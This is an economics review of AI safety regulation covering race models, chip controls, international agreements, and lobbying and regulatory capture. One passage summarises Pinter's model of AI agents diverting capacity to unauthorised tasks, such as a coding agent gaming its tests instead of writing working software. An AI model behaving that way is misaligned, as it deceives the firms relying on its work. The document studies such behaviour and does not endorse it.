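Whether the rule helps depends on both its coverage and its strictness. When it binds both developers, any floor above 0.05 improves safety. When it binds only the leader, a floor below 0.25 does nothing, a floor between 0.25 and 0.45 makes disaster more likely, and a stricter one makes it less likely. The follower gives up only as much safety as it needs to win, so it can be more careful when the leader faces a stricter rule. A weak floor chosen as a compromise can therefore be the worst choice. But even the strict floor takes away most of the leader's payoff, so the leader's government may oppose the rule although it lowers the risk.

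These one-sided results assume the leader keeps competing at the legal minimum. If it openly gave up, the follower would have no reason to cut safety. They also assume the leader was already as safe as it could be without losing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader fears disaster enough to use its whole lead for safety, but a real developer that ignores harm to outsiders may not. A national rule could then require some additional safety without causing the leader to lose its place.

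Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign follower to his model of a rapid AI takeoff and finds that one-sided rules can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. If the follower races and the leader's country imposes no rule, the global risk is 80 per cent. Capping the monthly risk from the leader's own models cuts the catastrophe risk from the leader alone from 75 to 65 per cent, but raises the global risk to 97 per cent. Requiring the leader to use older models for its research cuts its own risk to 68 per cent, but raises the global risk to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability.

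If the leader instead devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to capability research and 25 per cent to safety throughout, the global chance of catastrophe falls to 41 per cent. A one-sided rule can therefore help even in a dangerous race, but only if it slows the leader at the right time. All these figures are for a race in which the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, for instance by using its AI to stop the other. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, being ahead gives much less protection.

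### How the race between states changes the calculation

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend Armstrong and colleagues' model to two states in which the one with the higher score does not always win. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 wins is

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, and an 88 per cent chance when m is 10. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the extreme case where m is infinite. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting safety buys a larger increase in the chance of winning. The sudden drop in safety when a one-sided floor passes 0.25 probably reflects the extreme case too. If luck also affects who wins, a follower gains less by undercutting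 and a leader loses less by complying.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that making capabilities public can lead rivals to discover that they are far apart and race less hard, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. Inspectors who check safety to enforce a rule may also reveal how close the rivals are. The harm would be greatest in a close race where the rule doesn't bind one rival.

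Emery-Xu and colleagues begin with a model in which only the winner can cause a disaster, then extend it so that the loser's safety also affects the risk. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more relative to the winner's. Safety is then partly a public good, so each state can rely on the other's precautions and take fewer of its own. A government that exempts its own developers to keep them ahead would still face the danger from the developer that comes second.

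*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races between states, finds that a trailing state waits to deploy a dangerous technology until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state has little capability. Under those conditions, a rule that leaves the leader ahead does not provoke a reckless response, but one that lets the trailing state catch up might.

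It therefore matters how far foreign developers trail. Using data published in 2025, Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, but percentage scores on tests are hard to convert into months. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that the follower trails by four to eight months and would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. Neither figure measures how far developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the rest.

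The year is longer than the lag because the follower learns from the leader. Suppose the follower gains a units of capability a month from its own research and also closes a fraction δ of the gap G each month by copying. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

Copying slows as the gap narrows because less is left to copy. If a follower starts six months behind and takes twelve months to catch up, copying must initially supply about 80 per cent of its progress. Gan infers that share from the assumed times, so it is not independent evidence that a leader could safely pause for a year.

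Abiri argues that because the gap is shrinking, sacrificing safety gains only a brief advantage. The race model partly supports him. If the gap falls from 0.2 to 0.05, safety without a rule falls to about 0.06, so an unregulated race between near-equals is extremely dangerous. A floor of 0.5 on the leader alone would raise the winner's safety to about 0.45, but the follower would win. When the gap is small and the rule is strict, the objection is therefore mainly about who wins, and its strength depends on how much worse one thinks the world would be if the follower won.

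### Market access

A government can extend its safety floor to foreign developers by requiring every model sold in its market to meet it. Suppose that market provides a share v of the prize, and a follower that wins with a safety level below the floor loses that share. If the leader is at the floor f, undercutting gives the follower about (1 − v)(f − 0.2), while staying behind gives it 0.2f. The follower therefore stays behind if the regulated market provides at least two-thirds of the prize when the floor is 0.5, or at least 40 per cent when the floor is 0.3.

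The weaker floor made disaster more likely when it bound only the leader, but now it raises safety because the follower no longer finds it worthwhile to undercut. This works best against a company that needs foreign customers. A state that wants a military advantage may give up the sales, and a developer that publishes an open-weight model may have few sales to lose. To restrict an open-weight model, a government would have to act against the companies that host or use it, and it could not recall copies already downloaded.

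### Chip controls and the price of computing power

Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, so governments can also restrict the supply of chips to developers that ignore the floor, to try to slow them down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, widening the gap between developers from 0.2 to 0.3 raises safety from 0.25 to 0.375, even without a floor. If the controls also raised enmity from 0.8 to 1, safety would rise only to 0.3.

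Gan finds a modest benefit from a rough version of such controls. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. If the leader uses the extra time to pause longer, the global chance of catastrophe falls from 29 to 24 per cent. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader's methods lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months and cuts the chance to 18 per cent. Protecting research secrets therefore reduces the risk more than restricting chips in his example, but he does not model either policy's cost or feasibility.

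Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask a related question: what happens to safety when the price of computing power changes? In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance and safety are

p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

s = A × (computing power for safety)^α × p^−θ

Here s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance, respectively, rise with computing power. If θ is positive, better performance makes a system harder to keep safe.

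If computing power becomes cheaper and a developer buys c times as much for each purpose, its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). For example, suppose α = β = 0.5, the developer buys four times as much, and its odds of avoiding disaster start at 4 to 1 (80 per cent). Those odds fall to about 2.8 to 1 (74 per cent) if θ is 1.5, but rise to about 5.7 to 1 (85 per cent) if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find that for identical developers, a higher price improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. They checked their claims by solving the model for many parameter values but did not prove them.

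A tax on everyone's computing power could therefore make AI less safe. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 study in which, as language models grew, their helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates. This suggests that cheaper computing power may help safety, but it is weak evidence about the dangers of much more capable models.

In the same model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. This assumes that the developer values better performance only as a way to win. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk, because performance may outpace safety while the rivals are still in the race. Even subsidising the developer that fears disaster more can backfire, since its less cautious rival may cut safety to keep up.

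Chip controls raise one side's costs instead of lowering the other's, so these results apply to them only by analogy. Still, the results suggest that a control strong enough to force a rival out of the race may have a different effect from one that only makes it harder for the rival to keep up.

### Verified agreements between countries

If two governments each apply the floor to their own developers, neither has to fear that the other will undercut it. The difficulty is enforcement, because no regulator has authority over both governments. Gan models an agreement in which both countries pause capability research, continue safety research and pay for monitoring. If one country discovers that the other is cheating, it resumes its own capability research.

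In his example, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected and 1.0 if the other side discovers the cheating in time and the race resumes. Cheating undetected therefore gains it 0.7, while being discovered lowers its payoff by 2.2. By the same condition that applies to fines, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, because 0.32 × 2.2 is about 0.7. Monitoring can therefore work even when it is far from perfect, but at that detection rate a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Each country would also have to believe that the other would resume racing if it discovered cheating, and both may still race if neither trusts the agreement.

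Monitors have to detect cheating before the cheating country gains a decisive lead, and they have less time to do so as the pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing and a secret programme that starts later can move faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, but only 8.6 months if it waited a year and 5.7 months if it waited two. Faster cheating requires more intensive monitoring, which eventually costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. The agreement can last until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but it cannot start if monitoring costs twice as much.

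An agreement between near-equals is harder still. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, from 2035 to 2040, far longer than the agreement in Gan's main example could last. Gan's dates depend on invented values for survival and national control, so they show which conditions matter but do not predict how long a treaty would last.

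A shared safety requirement can make such an agreement last longer. If the follower must match the leader's safety research while both comply, cooperation becomes less dangerous and so more valuable to both countries. They are then willing to pay for more monitoring and less tempted to cheat. In the example, the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9 if verifying the safety research adds nothing to the cost of monitoring. Any added cost shortens the extension, and an increase of about 27 per cent in monitoring costs would cancel it.

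## The case that new rules block beneficial development

A safety floor slows every developer, which stops them from undercutting one another on safety. If society loses more from the delay than it gains from the extra safety, the floor lowers welfare even when every developer obeys it.

In the earlier testing example, both months of tests were worthwhile for society. Suppose each month of delay also costs users $25 million in benefits beyond what they would have paid, on top of the $10 million that the tests cost. The first month is still worthwhile, because it prevents $40 million of harm at a total cost of $35 million. The second month prevents only $30 million, so a two-month floor is worse than a one-month floor by $5 million per developer. If only one developer waited, some of its users could switch to its rival's model in the meantime. A floor that delays both developers ends the race,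 but it also raises the cost of delay by removing this option.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe two versions of the case for regulatory restraint. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer wants "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and helps industry set voluntary standards. Mario Draghi, in his review of European competitiveness, urges the EU to focus on closing its innovation gap. Critics of regulation also warn that compliance costs shut out small firms and that rules encourage lobbying, but the argument that rules delay beneficial development doesn't depend on either claim.

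### When cutting corners is better for every developer

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race in which safety is sometimes not worth the time it takes. Two developers need W rounds of work to reach a prize B. A developer that takes precautions pays c each round and moves at speed 1. One that skips them pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1, but with probability p a setback wipes out everything it has earned. Precautions remove this risk. The developers also share a small income b each round, in proportion to their speeds.

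In a short race, the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than b and c, so we can ignore the small terms. Measured in units of B/W, the average payoffs per round are

- both safe: 1/2 each
- both unsafe: (1 − p)s/2 each
- one of each: (1 − p)s for the unsafe developer and 0 for the safe one.

The speed s multiplies the unsafe payoffs because the same prize arrives after fewer rounds. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)s/2, which gives

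p > 1 − 1/s.

Developers in the model do not work out their best strategy. They belong to a large population, race against one another in pairs, and tend to copy whoever earns more. The chance that one developer copies another is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the other's payoff minus its own and β measures how strongly payoffs guide imitation. Now and then a developer tries a strategy at random. In a large population, the strategy that spreads more easily is the one that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Safety therefore wins out if 1/2 + 0 is greater than (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, which gives

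p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The second threshold is higher because an unsafe developer also profits by taking the prize from safe rivals, which does not increase the developers' combined payoff. If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the first threshold is 33 per cent and the second is 78 per cent. The table shows payoffs for a prize worth 100 per round.

| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Which strategy spreads | Gain per developer from forcing both to be safe |
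|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe | −10 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Unsafe | +20 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Safe | 0 |

Han and colleagues call risks below 33 per cent the innovation zone, because both developers gain from taking the risk. The dilemma zone runs from 33 to 78 per cent, where both developers would be better off acting safely but imitation leads them to act unsafely. The compliance zone lies above 78 per cent, where developers choose safety without a law. A rule that forces everyone to be safe helps only in the dilemma zone and does harm in the innovation zone.

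With five developers instead of two, the dilemma zone runs from 33 to 94 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who cuts corners and wins. Developers that start safely and then copy their rival's last move do not change the thresholds in a short race, although people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* did respond to their opponent's last move. Occasional inspections also achieve little if the only penalty is losing that round's income, which is tiny compared with the prize.

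The model assumes that the winner takes the whole prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most existing models make this assumption, although AI development need not work this way. If a safe developer still earned a good income in second place, developers would have less reason to cut corners on safety, and the dilemma zone would be narrower.

### Long races

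When the prize is far away, the income from each round matters more. Speed then mainly determines how the developers split that income, so skipping precautions benefits them as a group only by saving the cost c.

Suppose each round brings in 4, precautions cost 1, and unsafe conduct is exposed 30 per cent of the time. An exposed developer loses its income for that round, and a safe rival collects all of it. By the formulas in Han and colleagues, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if the risk of a setback is below 45 per cent, but safety spreads whenever the risk is above 34 per cent. Between 34 and 45 per cent, developers are more cautious than is good for them jointly, because each hopes to collect an exposed rival's income. In that range, a regulator who wanted to maximise their payoffs would encourage risk-taking.

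This reversal depends on monitoring. If unsafe conduct were never detected, the same numbers would produce an ordinary dilemma between 50 and 64 per cent. Han and colleagues find that the reversal covers a wider region when some developers stay safe only until a rival cuts corners, but their payoffs assume that such a developer faces no setback risk once it starts cutting corners too.

### Counting everyone else

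"Welfare" in these results means the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues leave out harm to the public, which is the usual reason for regulating safety. They test a version in which one developer's setback also hurts its rival, but this doesn't change the short-race thresholds, because a safe developer racing an unsafe one earns almost nothing anyway.

We can add the public to the model. Let V be the value of success to everyone, including users, and let H be the harm that a setback does on top of destroying that value. Safety is then better for society if

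p > (1 − 1/s) × V/(V + H).

With s = 1.5, the threshold falls from 33 per cent to 17 per cent if H equals V, and to 3.3 per cent if H is nine times V. Large benefits to users raise the threshold, but never above 33 per cent, because a setback destroys those benefits too. The case for regulatory restraint is therefore strongest for systems whose failures mostly hurt their developers and customers, and much weaker for a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

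The model also gives delay a lot of weight. Because it averages payoffs over rounds, a slow race counts as if it held up every later race too. If precautions add a month to the twelve months needed for each new generation of AI models, society loses one-thirteenth of the flow of benefits, and the threshold without outside harm is 7.7 per cent. If the delay happens only once and people discount the future at 10 per cent a year, the threshold is about 0.8 per cent. A permanent testing requirement therefore needs a stronger justification than a single pause of the same length.

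### Punishing only broken promises

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers that can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting its misconduct or refusing to collaborate with it. Doing so also slows the safe developer somewhat. If the penalty stops the unsafe developer completely, safe development spreads throughout the dilemma zone, even if the safe developer has to stop as well.

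A badly aimed rule does more harm when punishment slows unsafe developers a lot and punishers only a little. Suppose punishment cuts an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 but the punisher's only from 1 to 0.7. The punisher now wins the race however small the risk of a setback, so safety can spread in the innovation zone too. At a 20 per cent risk, a complete switch to safety would lower each developer's payoff from 60 to 50.

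In the model, rewards that speed up safe developers do not have this side effect, but in the dilemma zone they usually reduce unsafe conduct less than punishment does. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and that strong sanctions suit technologies already known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft.

Another way to avoid punishing developers for useful risks is to let them choose whether the rule applies to them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers that can promise each other to take precautions. The promise counts only if both make it, and only a developer that breaks it faces a penalty. A developer that refuses to promise may cut corners without penalty, but its rival will then do the same.

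The payoffs in the table show why this works. Two developers that promise safety and keep their word get 50 each. If either refuses to promise, both cut corners, and each gets 30 when the risk is 60 per cent or 60 when it is 20 per cent. Promising is therefore better for a developer when the risk is above 33 per cent, the same threshold above which safety is better for both, so the regulator does not need to know the threshold. The penalty is needed only to deter cheats, who at a 60 per cent risk could get 60 by promising safety and then cutting corners. Han and colleagues find that some cheats survive when penalties are weak.

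*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares the three policies. Punishing all unsafe conduct reduces it in the dilemma zone but also suppresses useful risk-taking, while punishing only broken promises avoids most of that loss. The results cover short races between two developers, and a promise among many developers would be harder to arrange.

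A voluntary promise also does nothing for outsiders. If harm to the public is nine times the value of success, society benefits from precautions at any risk above 3.3 per cent, but developers have no reason to promise them until the risk reaches 33 per cent. Between those figures, only a rule that binds unwilling developers or makes them pay for the harm can help.

### More misbehaviour can come with more welfare

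Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives a similar warning based on a different argument. In his model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which use part of it for an unauthorised task, a behaviour Pinter calls diversion. For example, a software agent might work on passing its tests without producing software that does what the firm needs. An honest but failed attempt to fix a bug does not count as diversion. More diversion across the economy raises the chance of a loss that affects everyone.

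With one industry, firms install too much AI capacity under the model's assumptions, and a small cut by all of them raises welfare. With two industries, the result can reverse. Suppose the economy combines software with consumer devices, and device makers install more AI capacity. Devices become more plentiful, so useful software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The software agent, which also values its firm's profit, then moves some capacity back to useful work. Device makers ignore this benefit, so they invest too little.

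In Pinter's main numerical example, agents divert about 61 per cent of capacity in the first sector and 0.25 per cent in the second. Expanding the second sector slightly lowers total diversion and raises welfare. He repeats the exercise with 27 combinations of how strongly the agents value their unauthorised tasks. A small expansion of the second sector raises welfare in 25 of them but reduces total diversion in only 14. In the other 11 cases where welfare rises, the extra useful production outweighs the added risk.

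A regulator who judged policies by diversion alone would reject those 11 expansions. Lower diversion also does not always mean lower risk. In a variant where each unit of diversion adds only a tenth as much risk in the first sector as in the second, expanding the second sector lowers total diversion but makes the common loss more likely. Welfare still rises because the extra production is worth more than the added expected loss.

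All 27 settings vary one constructed example, and the model has no race between developers, so the figure of 25 out of 27 does not mean that expansion is usually right. The model also gives some support to regulation, since a small charge on AI capacity in both sectors raises welfare in all 27 settings. In the main example, a charge on the first sector alone raises welfare more, while a charge on the second sector alone lowers it.

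In Pinter's model, firms can also pay to check their agents' work. Requiring more checks does not always raise welfare, because useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable for the agents. But welfare rises if firms move a little spending from new capacity to checking. A rule that slows expansion and directs the savings to checks can therefore raise welfare even when requiring more checks alone would not.

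### Waiting in order to learn

Delay is worth more if people use the time to find out how dangerous a technology is. Suppose a new system has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 100 to society and a 20 per cent chance of doing 300 of permanent harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of 20, so a simple comparison of benefits and harms favours release. If a year of tests would reveal which it is, and the delay reduces the benefit of a good system by 10 per cent, then waiting has an expected value of 72, because society would release the system only if it were good.

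If the tests reveal nothing, waiting only postpones the same risk and is worth 18. Defenders of faster adoption can add that some harms become visible only when people use a system. Society could release the system to a tenth of users, learn from the result, and release it to the rest a year later if it is safe, which is worth about 67. If people could also withdraw a bad system quickly enough to limit its harm to 30, releasing the system to everyone at once would be worth 74, more than any form of waiting. Delay is therefore most useful when tests can reveal a harm before release and nobody can reverse it afterwards.

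In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman study how quickly society should adopt a technology that spreads through many sectors while society learns about its risks. They find that adoption should be gradual and usually speed up over time. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption. A rough intuition is that faster progress puts more of the benefits and harms in the future, so society gives up less by starting slowly and gains more from learning.

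This answers the claim that a fast-improving technology is too valuable to delay, but only for damage of that kind. A gradual release also gives little protection if a single copy in the wrong hands can do all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt a technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the harm it causes, and that regulating every sector alike helps but is generally not enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively favour both a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

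### What a regulator needs to know

To place a race in one of the three zones, a regulator has to know how long precautions take and how much risk they remove. Developers' schedules give some evidence of the time. The reduction in risk is much harder to estimate, and assuming that precautions work perfectly, as the model does, hides this difficulty. If precautions that add a month to a year-long project cut the risk of a setback only from 10 to 5 per cent, the developers would jointly do better without them, and the case for a rule would depend on harm to outsiders.

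Imposing a rule can be the better choice even when the regulator is unsure which zone applies. In the table, forcing both developers to be safe lowers each one's payoff by 10 if the risk is 20 per cent and raises it by 20 if the risk is 60 per cent. A regulator who thinks the two risks equally likely should impose the rule, because the average gain is 5 per developer. Finding out the risk first would raise the average gain to 10, because the regulator could then leave low-risk developers alone. A short study would therefore be worthwhile, but one that took years might lose more through delay than it gained.

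Developers are often best placed to supply the facts that regulators lack. But *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that they often disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs about its risks truthfully. A developer may understate a danger to avoid delay, or exaggerate it if the resulting rule would keep competitors out. In the paper's model, the policy with the best guaranteed result is a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation, similar to a regulatory sandbox, in which firms may test a new technology within set limits. The regulator can set both without knowing how developers will learn about the risks.

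## How rent-seeking changes the value of a rule

A developer that exaggerates a danger to keep competitors out is seeking a rent, which is income above the minimum needed to attract a resource to its use. Suppose a safety law requires a licence that is worth $1 billion in extra profit because few companies can get one. Companies will spend money to get it, and if they spend enough, the law can lower welfare even when its safety benefits exceed its direct costs.

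### Why a protected profit becomes a cost

Economists used to measure the harm from a monopoly by the sales it prevents. The monopolist in the earlier pollution example sells 40 fewer units than competing firms would. Pollution aside, buyers would value those units at 800 more than they cost to make. Economists did not count the monopolist's profit of 1,600 as a loss, because the owner receives what the buyers pay.

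*The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (Tullock 2008, first published in 1967) points out that studies of this kind had always found very small costs. Those studies left out what firms spend to become monopolists. *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner 1974) compares this spending to the costs of theft. The thief gains what the victim loses, but society loses the thief's working time and whatever owners spend on protection.

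Posner assumes that firms keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to the expected value of the monopoly, and that the price of the resources they use does not rise as they buy more. Their spending then equals the whole monopoly profit, which raises the loss in the example from 800 to 2,400.

The difference is larger when a monopoly raises prices only slightly. Harberger estimated the loss from monopoly in American manufacturing at 0.1 per cent of national output, assuming an average price increase of about 6 per cent. Posner calculates that the profits at stake would then be 3.3 per cent of output. He does not trust this figure, because Harberger identified monopolies by their high profits, and a firm that has spent its expected profit on becoming a monopolist appears to earn an ordinary return. Posner suspects that much of the true cost lies in regulated industries, where an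 agency can keep out entrants more reliably than a secret cartel.

*The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (Krueger, 1974) describes how firms spend resources to get import licences. When a government allocates licences for materials in proportion to factory capacity, firms build capacity they do not need. When it divides licences among all the wholesalers who apply, too many small wholesalers enter the market. When officials decide case by case, firms pay for trips to the capital or hire the officials' relatives. Similarly, if a regulator allocated permits to train AI models according to the computing power each developer owned, developers would have a reason to buy more chips than they need.

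Krueger estimates that rents of all kinds came to 7.3 per cent of India's national income in 1964, and that import licences alone were worth about 15 per cent of Turkey's national output in 1968. These figures measure the size of the rents, but the resources people used up competing for them are much harder to observe.

### How much contenders spend

In the contest model that bears Tullock's name, each contender's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the rent is V, a contender spends x and the others together spend Y, its expected gain is

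V × x/(x + Y) − x.

It spends until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

With n identical contenders, Y = (n − 1)x, so each spends V(n − 1)/n². Together they spend

V(n − 1)/n.

Suppose a rule has a net benefit of $0.6 billion before any lobbying and creates a rent of $1 billion. Two contenders for the rent would spend $0.25 billion each, or $0.5 billion in total, leaving society with a net gain of $0.1 billion. With three contenders, the rule would cause a slight net loss. Five would spend only $0.16 billion each, but their total of $0.8 billion would leave a net loss of $0.2 billion. As the number of contenders grows, total spending approaches the whole rent, as in Posner's account.

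Two sides lobbying over a rule spend much less when one values winning far more than the other. If they value winning at V₁ and V₂, they spend V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂) in total. Suppose a large developer would gain $1 billion from a rule, while the small firms it would shut out can organise only well enough to act as if they had $100 million at stake. The two sides then spend $91 million in total, and the large developer wins 91 per cent of the time. Low lobbying spending therefore does not prove that a rule is harmless. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that this imbalance leads technology laws to favour large incumbents, since a few companies share the benefits of a badly designed rule while its costs are spread thinly over everyone else.

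These examples take the rule as given and let companies compete only for the rent. Bhagwati, Brecher and Srinivasan, in *DUP Activities and Economic Theory*, distinguish this case from lobbying that determines the policy itself. In that second case, one cannot value the rule first and subtract the lobbying spending afterwards, because without the lobbying the legislature might have passed a different rule or none.

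### When lobbying is not a loss

Spending on rent-seeking is a loss to society only to the extent that it uses up resources. If the government auctioned the licences, taxpayers would receive what the winners paid, so the payments would be a transfer. In the example with five contenders, if half of the $0.8 billion went to the government as fees, the loss would be $0.4 billion and the rule would still raise welfare by $0.2 billion. A lobbyist's salary, by contrast, pays for time that the lobbyist could have spent on other work. Some of that time may be useful, because lobbyists also give regulators facts that improve a rule.

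Krueger points out that bribes waste resources as well as transferring money from companies to officials, because people compete for the jobs in which officials collect bribes. Applicants may spend years earning extra qualifications, or stay unemployed while they wait for a post.

Bhagwati showed in 1982 that pure waste can raise welfare in an economy that is already distorted. Wasting a resource means losing whatever it would otherwise have produced. If it would have gone into an overexpanded activity that does more harm than good, society is better off when someone wastes it.

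Lobbying could benefit society if it draws money away from a harmful race between AI developers. Suppose the last dollar a developer spends on speed earns it a dollar but makes society 30 cents worse off, because the spending mostly takes customers from a rival and adds danger. If the developer moves $100 million from speed to lobbying, society gains $30 million even though the lobbying produces nothing. If the last dollar spent on speed instead made society 40 cents better off, the same move would lose society $40 million. Developers would still be spending too much on speed, but moving the money to wasteful lobbying helps only when the spending it replaces does net harm.

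Lobbying lowers welfare if the money comes from safety instead. In the earlier made-up example of an AI rule, the last dollar of safety investment prevents four dollars of harm, so moving $100 million from safety to lobbying would cause about $400 million in extra harm. If each dollar spent on speed does 30 cents of harm, lobbying lowers welfare when more than 7 per cent of its budget comes from safety and the rest from speed.

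Bhagwati's result therefore carries over to AI only if almost all the resources used for lobbying would otherwise have been spent harmfully on speed. That seems unlikely, because a developer's safety researchers are the obvious people to brief officials about dangerous models, and briefings take time away from testing. Lobbying is also a poor way to slow a race, because a company short of staff rather than cash may pay for lobbying without buying fewer chips.

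### Whether companies seek stricter or weaker rules

Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" explains how a rule can attract both sincere and self-interested supporters. Baptists want to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers support the ban because it brings them customers. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, compares AI safety campaigners to the Baptists and leading developers to the bootleggers. It argues that strong competition gives those developers a motive to raise their rivals' costs. Quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023, and about ten companies are close behind the five or six that have taken turns in the lead.

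R Street shows that developers have a motive to seek such protection, but it does not document a case in which one obtained it. A developer's support for a rule also would not prove that the rule was harmful. In the testing example, a one-month floor benefits society and raises both developers' profits.

Researchers who study lobbying over AI more often find companies trying to weaken or prevent rules. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024, mostly from American government, universities and civil society. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. They mentioned attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing-power threshold for stricter rules. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One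 thought developers had not yet earned enough from their products to seek protection from competitors, and another thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, that is, bent it towards their own interests at the public's expense. These were the views of well-placed observers before most AI laws took effect. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and none of the experts then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The argument that developers earn too little to want protection also weakens as their revenues grow.

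Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They drew 25 from a collection that researchers had shared and 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Using a list of 27 methods of influence, they counted 249 instances. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15).

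The count shows a wide range of methods but is weak evidence of how often companies use each one. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the researchers' collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles, so the frequencies depend heavily on which articles are included. Capture was also hard to identify. Two people read each article, and before discussing it they had identified exactly the same methods in 21 articles and no method in common in 35. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure whether any of these methods changed a regulation.

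Public comments on proposed rules are better documented. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. If businesses were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, their comments would be expected to cite the most sources.

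Commenters of every kind cited their own organisation's work, and 38 of them made about 55 per cent of all such citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society groups. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of companies capturing regulators through public comments alone, though companies could still influence them in other ways. Trade associations often speak for businesses, and they cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, so a company can leave the detailed argument to its association. A company that can get a private meeting also has less need to win an argument in writing.

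None of these studies measures the size of rents or the resources that companies spend on winning them, but they suggest that a regulator should worry at least as much about a rule losing its useful parts as about a rule being too strict. Suppose a rule would prevent $1 billion of harm at a direct cost of $0.4 billion, for a net gain of $0.6 billion. Lobbyists, at a cost of $0.1 billion, then persuade the legislature to drop the hardest tests, and the weakened rule prevents only $0.3 billion of harm but still costs $0.25 billion. Including the cost of lobbying, the result is a net loss of $0.05 billion, even though nobody has won protection from competitors.

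### Why a developer might ask for binding law

Companies sometimes ask for regulation. A developer may want protection from new competitors, as the bootlegger theory suggests, or less pressure to race, like the developers in the testing example. The clauses it prefers depend on which motive it has.

| Clause | A developer that wants shelter prefers | A developer that wants relief prefers |
|---|---|---|
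| Threshold | Coverage of small developers as well | Coverage of developers close enough to win the race |
| Exemptions | Exemptions for its own existing models | No exemption for any close rival |
| Level of safety | A level it already meets | A level above what it can afford alone |
| Enforcement | High costs of entry and few later checks | Regular checks on all leading developers |

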